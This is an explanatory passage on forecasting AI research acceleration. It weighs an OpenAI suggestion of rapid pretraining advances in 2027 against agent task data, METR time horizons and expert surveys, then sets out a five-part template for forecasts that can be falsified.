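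### OpenAI's suggestion of an avalanche in 2027

Pachocki wrote in November that OpenAI could conceivably see a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics, with AI contributing to the discoveries. As some evidence of AI's growing role, Huxiu reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the company's coding agent Codex contributed to insights about pretraining.

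The odds of success on those tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which is rapid progress. But if the hours are human working time, a 46% success rate implies a time horizon of only about three hours on OpenAI's tasks. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on its own tasks. The comparison is loose because the developers and tasks differ, but it suggests that work inside an AI lab is harder to automate than the tasks in METR's test suite.

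Mathematics may be a poor guide to pretraining. A computer can easily check a finished proof, while a new training method needs experiments, perhaps including a large one, before anyone knows whether it works. Faster progress also would not prove that automated research was responsible. Three of the four metrics in Epoch AI's earlier test accelerated around 2024, probably because of reasoning models.

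The suggestion also lacks a number. Pachocki expects new abilities when loss reaches 0.68–0.70, and OpenAI has reached about 0.76. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to the models released since February 2026, loss would reach that range in five or six months. Reaching it by the middle of 2027 would therefore only continue the current trend, while an avalanche would require loss to fall clearly faster.

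### Stating a forecast that can fail

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) whether effective compute would grow by a larger factor in some two-year period before 2029 than in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At Ho and colleagues' older estimate of about 15× a year, six years of growth is a factor of 11 million, so fitting it into two years would require about 3,400× a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave such a two-year period a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

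In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. This forecast and the much less confident one about tripling the pace of progress can both be reasonable, because a system could build its successor without tripling the pace, for instance if experiments were the bottleneck.

A forecast of AI progress needs at least these five parts. The last column gives an example for the two years from January 2027.

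| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The measure, its version and which models count | The best ECI score among released models, with old and new scores from the same version of the index |
| Input path | Growth in training compute and in research effort | Training compute doubles every year and research effort triples |
| *r* | The value, and how effort is weighted | 1, with equal weight on staff and experimental compute |
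| Share of research automated | The share of work AI does, and whether it will change | The share of staff time that AI replaces stays at its January 2027 level |
| What would falsify it | A result and a date | A rise of less than 15 or more than 25 points by January 2029 |

With *r* at 1, tripling research effort triples efficiency. Effective compute then grows 6× a year, which gives 10 ECI points a year in the earlier illustration, or 20 over the two years. The forecaster also has to explain how effort can triple while compute only doubles. Faster hiring might explain it, but more work by AI systems would contradict the assumption about automation.

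That assumption is currently the hardest to check. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli notes that it published only totals. Lorica argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention in 2027 as the usual performance measures.

The falsifying result has to be too large to be explained by measurement error. Each ECI score is uncertain by two or three points, so after one year a rise of 10 points is hard to distinguish from the 7 expected if efficiency slows along with compute. After two years the gap is 6 points, which is easier to detect. If compute has grown 4× a year instead of 2×, a rise of 28 points doesn't refute the forecast, because its stated conditions weren't met. The forecaster should say so in advance and give a second forecast for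 that case.
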